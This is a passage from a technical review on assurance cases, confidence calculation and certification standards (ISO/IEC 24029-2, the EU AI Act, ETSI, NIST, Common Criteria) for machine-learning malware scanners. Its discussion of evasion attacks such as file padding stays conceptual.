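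The classifier proof establishes only one of the six subclaims, the one about the classifier. Here the proof takes one line, because $2a - 1$ rises with $a$. For a monotone network with thousands of features, proving the same subclaim would require a verifier or a special training method. The proof would still be valuable, because testing cannot cover every combination of features. Other proofs could help with some of the other five subclaims, especially the one about features.

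The tolerated miss rate of one in 1,000 is a reasonable allowance for accidents that affect files at random, such as disk faults. It can't cover a weakness that an attacker can trigger, so the features subclaim has to hold for every file, however low its average failure rate.

### What happens to a doubt

Assurance 2.0 is a framework for writing and checking assurance cases. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that existing cases worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but poorly for machine learning and security. One remedy it proposes is a systematic search for defeaters.

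*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle doubts about an assurance case. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates it and either dismisses it or turns it into a specific defeater with its own supporting argument. Until they resolve the doubt, that part of the case and every claim above it, including the top claim, count as unsupported.

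An investigation can refute the defeater. For example, if a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic confirms the proof about the classifier, a bug in the verifier no longer matters. The refuted defeater stays in the file as a comment, so later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer.

An investigation can also sustain the defeater, as it would for the scanner's subclaim about attackers. A red team could pack ten macros into one encrypted macro, and the gateway would deliver the file. The vendor would then have to change the system or the claim. The gateway could refuse encrypted macros, but criminals could still merge ten macros into one long one. It could run every spreadsheet with macros in a sandbox, which would need its own subclaim and evidence. The vendor could instead limit the top claim to criminals who only add content. That claim would be easier to defend but much less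 useful, and buyers could see why from the case.

The remaining option is to accept the flaw as a residual risk, which is allowed only if the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, warn that small risks can add up. They suggest, for instance, that ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable but 100 would not. A known way to get malware past the scanner would be too serious to accept, even if nobody had used it yet.

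### How confidence combines

Suppose the vendor has repaired the attacker subclaim, and reviewers are 95% confident in each of the six subclaims. Multiplying the six figures gives $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$, but this is correct only if the subclaims fail independently. They may not. If the engineers misunderstood Excel's file format, the extractor could miss macros and the mail system could fail to recognise some spreadsheets, so two subclaims would be false for the same reason. Without knowing how the doubts are related, reviewers can conclude only that

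$$1 - 6 \times 0.05 = 0.70 \;\le\; P(\text{all six are true}) \;\le\; 0.95.$$

The lower limit applies if no two subclaims can fail together, and the upper limit if they all fail together.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both multiplication and the lower limit to part of a case for the claim that an AI model would not add to the risk of cyberattacks. To have 95% confidence in that part, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

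When all the subclaims must hold, multiplying the confidence in each is too pessimistic if they share causes of failure. Multiplying the doubts left by two pieces of evidence for the same claim is more dangerous, because shared causes make the result too optimistic. For example, if a code review and a set of tests each leave a 10% doubt that the extractor finds every macro, multiplying the doubts gives 1%. But if the reviewers and testers relied on the same mistaken description of the file format, the doubt could still be 10%.

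Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidences in the subclaims, or adding up the doubts to get a lower limit on overall confidence. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the result shrinks as a case grows and depends little on how the argument works. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims are related. The table applies these rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

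| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | at least 55% |
| All necessary, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All necessary, each building on the one before | Multiply 90% by the conditional confidences (here 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
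| All support the same claim and overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| All support the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The rule for combining confidence in the subclaims can affect the result more than the individual figures do. The scanner's subclaims must all be true, and each depends on the earlier ones, so reviewers should estimate how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true. If they can't, they can add up the probabilities that each subclaim is false, which avoids overstating confidence in the whole case.

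Averaging confidence across the subclaims would be a serious mistake here. With 95% confidence in five subclaims and 5% in the one about the mail system, the average is 80%, even though malware could almost certainly get through. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss similar counterexamples. They answer that reviewers must first check that every subclaim is true and that the argument is logically sound, so a case with such a weak subclaim would be rejected before anyone calculated its overall confidence. This is a good rule, but it makes the logical check much more important than the final percentage.

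Their method can also lower confidence when supporting evidence is added. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if reviewers are only 90% confident that the two are independent, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gets about 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. Redundant evidence shouldn't lower confidence. Even if the two overlapped completely, testing would still give 95%, so the combined figure should be at least $0.9 \times 99.5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% \approx 99\%$.

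A more useful calculation for a buyer includes the cost of being wrong. Let $P$ be the confidence in the case, $R_1$ the risk if the case is right and $R_2$ the risk if it is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the overall risk as

$$R = P R_1 + (1 - P) R_2.$$

Suppose the promised miss rate is 0.1%, but criminals would get half their files through if the assurance case is wrong. If the vendor is 95% confident in the case, the expected miss rate is $0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 50\% \approx 2.6\%$. Lowering the promised rate to 0.01% would only reduce this to 2.5%, whereas raising the confidence to 99% would reduce it to 0.6%. The vendor would therefore gain more from investigating doubts about the mail system than from strengthening the promise.

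All these percentages are personal judgements, and false precision can do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

### Whether assurance cases find faults

Few studies have measured whether assurance cases improve anything. The most detailed public test concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues wrote a case for the system that removes the particle beam before it can damage the machine. Four people produced the 506-part case from public documents in 91.9 days. The protection system cost roughly $200 million.

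The team found defeaters that the documents did not discuss in detail. CERN's experts confirmed all of them and added only a few. This is encouraging, but CERN's engineers may have already known about problems that were missing from the documents. Three of the four team members worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases and had audited parts of the same system years earlier. The study also did not compare the case with any other use of the same time, so it can't show that a case finds more faults than an ordinary expert review.

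Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, even though two of them helped write AMLAS. Much of that evidence consists of interviews and accounts of individual projects, and they acknowledge that detailed, compulsory standards might be a better use of the money. They want researchers to observe how engineers use safety cases and then test rival explanations of how the cases might help or harm. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that engineers found the cases useful for communicating safety arguments but lacked tools and experienced staff. That is a reason to expect some benefit, but engineers can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

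Critics also argue that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because the author starts from the desired conclusion and looks for support. Habli and colleagues consider this criticism credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. A scanner vendor also has a commercial reason for bias, since every sustained defeater delays a sale.

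Searching for defeaters should help, but the resulting list can mislead. One way to measure confidence in an assurance case is to count how many defeaters its authors have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. A vendor could resolve 18 trivial defeaters, leave two fatal ones open and report 18 out of 20. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording how serious each defeater is, what assumptions the assessment makes, and why the authors included or dismissed the defeater.

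Barrett and colleagues recommend having people from outside the company attack the assurance case. For a scanner, they could attack the argument and the running system together. The vendor could pay them for each working evasion within the scope of the top claim, which would give them a reason to find flaws that its own staff might prefer to miss.

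## What do certifiers and regulators accept as evidence?

A government agency that buys a mail scanner may want more than the vendor's own assurance case, such as a product certificate or evidence that the scanner complies with the law. A product certificate is a document from an outside body, not a proof about one input. None of the main standards and laws on AI security requires a proof about a classifier, and most require tests and documents about the whole system. One international standard explains how to carry out such proofs, but it covers only the neural network.

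### A standard for proofs about neural networks

That standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), has 23 pages on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. Under an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), an engineer models the network and states the requirement mathematically, then runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

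The draft defines stability as how much a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as how much the output varies. Stability is useful when the change is noise, and sensitivity when it is informative. A malware detector needs both, because padding a malicious PDF shouldn't change the verdict but inserting an exploit into a harmless one should. Robustness certificates cover only stability. The verified PDF classifier by Chen and colleagues, for example, failed on sensitivity when it missed exploits inserted into harmless documents.

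The draft also describes a network's inputs by conditions in the outside world. For a face detector, these might be that each face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and is more than 70% visible. A buyer can check such conditions more easily than a radius in feature space. A scanner vendor could specify spreadsheets of up to 10 megabytes, a limit that the mail gateway can enforce.

The draft's chapters cover the network from design to monitoring in use, but not the parsers, routers and rules around it. A vendor that follows the standard gets a well-documented first proof for the three-step method but still needs the other two. In 2025, two years after the standard came out, Cullen and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

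### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to support Article 15's paragraph on cybersecurity. According to the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), providers need, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including evasion.

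The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the laws listed in Annex I already regulate. One reason was that the supporting standards were late.

An ordinary mail scanner is probably not a high-risk system, because the amended definition of a safety component concerns the health and safety of people or property, not the security of data. But the draft standard can also apply to other AI systems, so customers might ask for it in contracts.

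Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that one such standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came into force on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will include cybersecurity. CEN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the cybersecurity standard is still a draft, with public consultation held from 15 May to 14 July 2026 and a formal vote still to come.

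The draft's chapter on verification and testing has headings for adversarial tests, assumptions about what attackers know, red teams and acceptance criteria, but none for formal proof. According to the introduction, the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A vendor could probably still offer a proof as one of its measures against evasion.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, a definition that fits image classifiers better than malware detectors. Its definition of model evasion is more useful because it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs. Adding two megabytes of padding to a file would count as model evasion, but perhaps not as an adversarial example.

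The draft does not cover ordinary IT security, so a vendor whose mail server delivers unscanned files whenever the scanner times out needs a different standard for that problem. Vendors can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets the act's essential requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

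### ETSI's baseline and NIST's taxonomy

ETSI, another European standards body, adopted a baseline for AI security in December 2025. ETSI (2025) requires developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and requires developers to test every model, application and system they release. It doesn't state how strong the attacks should be or how many may succeed, and it doesn't mention proofs of robustness.

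Some of ETSI's other provisions would help keep a proof valid. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so a customer can check that the installed classifier is the one the vendor verified. ETSI also recommends treating a major update as a new model that needs new tests. Another provision limits an AI system's permissions to those it needs, a principle that CaMeL enforces for agents.

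NIST, the American standards agency, has published a classification of attacks and defences rather than a list of requirements. NIST (2025) names three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. It also notes that smoothing usually certifies only some of the test inputs, and that formal verification takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some of the operations that networks use. Formal verification has since been scaled to larger networks, although transformers remain difficult.

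NIST also describes real attacks on a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, not the optimisation methods common in research. Cropping or blurring can alter most of an image's pixels, so a certificate for small changes would probably not have covered these attacks.

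According to NIST, people in fields such as avionics and cryptography use formal methods mainly where regulations require them, because the cost is so high. AI has made proofs about ordinary software much cheaper since NIST wrote that. But if security vendors behave the same way, few will prove anything about their classifiers until a regulator or a large customer asks for it.

### How Common Criteria evaluates a product

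Common Criteria is the main international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, and more than 30 countries recognise its certificates. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) explains the process from experience as an evaluator. The vendor writes a Security Target, which states the product's security claims and specifies which part will be examined. An accredited laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's manual, tests it against the claims and looks for vulnerabilities. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work.

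The resulting certificate applies to one version of the product in one configuration. Vendors can turn functions outside the boundary into assumptions. For example, a scanner's vendor might assume that the mail server sends every attachment to the scanner and never releases a quarantined file. The scanner's assurance case needed evidence for both statements, but in the Security Target the vendor can leave them to the customer. Patel accepts that each assumption may be reasonable, but warns that too many leave little for the evaluation to examine.

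Certified products can also have serious flaws. Patel cites a case in which researchers broke the security of a certified PIN entry device with little more than a paperclip, which they attached to a communication line inside the casing. Even a successful test can be hard to interpret. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows the rejection but not the reason. When a scanner quarantines a test file, the result alone doesn't show whether the classifier or some other rule stopped it.

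Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels of assurance. The table lists some of the evidence each level adds and how strong an attacker the product must resist in the evaluators' analysis.

| Level | Evidence about the design | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of the interfaces | not stated |
| EAL2 | Basic design, and the developer's test results | basic |
| EAL3 | Description of the architecture | basic |
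| EAL4 | Modular design, and the implementation | enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design with well-structured internals | moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of security policies, and a simple, layered design | high |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design | high |

A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, and a formal one also has a mathematical basis. EAL4 is probably the highest level that vendors can afford for an existing product line. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis.

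The American scheme no longer uses these levels. Each product must instead meet exactly the requirements in a published profile for its category. A vendor therefore gets no credit for proving its classifier monotone unless the profile requires such a proof.

### Why a trained network is hard to evaluate

At the higher levels, evaluators compare a product's specification with increasingly detailed designs and finally with its implementation. Common Criteria (2025) defines an "implementation representation" as the least abstract representation of the security functions, the one developers use to create those functions without further design work. This is usually the source code for ordinary software, but for a classifier it would be the weights and the code that runs them.

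The weights may fit the definition, but evaluators can't read 100,000 weights and compare them with the specification, as they can with a line of code that quarantines files with more than five macros. Training also produces the weights directly from examples, so there are no intermediate designs to check. The specification itself is incomplete, because nobody has an exact definition of "malicious" to compare the network with.

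Vendors can't easily solve this by formally modelling only the code around the network. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria describes EAL6 as requiring a formal model of selected security policies. But the Joint Interpretation Library's *SPM interpretation for CC:2022 transition* (2024), a guide for evaluators, explains that the requirement normally covers all the security functions in the Security Target. If the classifier decides which files to quarantine, it is one of those functions. The vendor could exclude the classifier from the evaluation, but the certificate would then not cover the part that detects new malware.

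Global properties offer a partial solution. For example, "the score never falls when the macro count rises" is a precise requirement, and a verifier can prove that the weights meet it without anyone having to read them. An evaluator could then confirm the proof with a separate checker, but would still need to test how much malware the scanner catches, because a useless scanner can also meet this requirement.

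The certificate also doesn't cover the new version when a vendor retrains its classifier. Patel reports that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A vendor that retrained every week would have replaced the classifier many times before its evaluation ended.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a proposal for aerospace software, is more specific about what has to stay fixed. It treats a network's weights as at least as essential as the code that runs it. It also assumes that the network is deterministic and rules out learning during use, because the system would then rely on an unverified model. These are sensible conditions for any proof. A security vendor could make its classifier deterministic by using integer arithmetic, and could meet the ban on learning during use by releasing each retrained classifier only after verifying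 it. Keeping the same classifier for years, as an aircraft maker might, would let too much new malware through.

### Certifying data, training and model separately

*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) stated that no certification scheme for machine learning existed and proposed a first one. In a traditional scheme, an authority specifies a property, a target and a way of collecting evidence. Under the proposed scheme, the authority specifies these separately for the training data, the training process and the finished model.

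One example is a deep-learning malware detector that monitors a computer's performance measurements. It must be robust against attackers who alter those measurements to hide malware.

| Factor | Requirement | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No samples planted by an attacker | None found | Passed |
| Training process | Randomized smoothing and adversarial training | Neither used | Failed |
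| Model | Catches over 95% of malware samples altered to evade it | Caught none | Failed |

Anisetti and colleagues rightly conclude that the detector is not robust enough to face attackers. They also argue that the model failed because the process factor failed. This is plausible, but they do not report training a second detector with the missing methods, which would test the explanation.

The process factor is the weakest evidence because it shows only whether developers used a method, not whether the method worked. For instance, Giri and colleagues used a form of randomized smoothing that produced invalid certificates, and a vendor that made the same mistake could still pass an inspection of its process.

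The model factor is more informative, especially when a detector fails. A detector that catches none of the altered samples is clearly vulnerable, but a 96% catch rate would show only that those particular attacks usually fail. A formal proof would be stronger evidence, and Anisetti and colleagues suggest adding abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval bounds.

Their rules for awarding certificates need tightening. They would allow a separate certificate for each factor that passes, so this detector could have one for its training data while missing every altered sample. A vendor could advertise that certificate without mentioning the other two results. It would be safer to award a certificate only when the model passes on all three factors.

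The proposal also doesn't cover the whole system. Anisetti and colleagues want to certify how an application behaves, but they leave certifying pipelines for future work. In their example, a full assessment would also have to check that attackers can't tamper with the performance measurements before the detector receives them.

### Whether any product has been certified this way

None of these standards, laws and papers mentions a deployed security product that an authority has certified based on a proof about its classifier. One may still exist, because this review didn't cover the public lists of certified products. Common Criteria and the American scheme both publish Security Targets, and searching those for robustness claims would be the best way to find one.

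An example would be surprising, though. Under the American scheme, a profile would first have to include the property. Under the levels, an evaluation that required formal models would have to cover the classifier and every other security function inside the boundary. A product that contains a verified classifier may well hold a certificate for other reasons, such as its encryption or access controls, and buyers would have to read the Security Target to see whether the evaluation covered the classifier.
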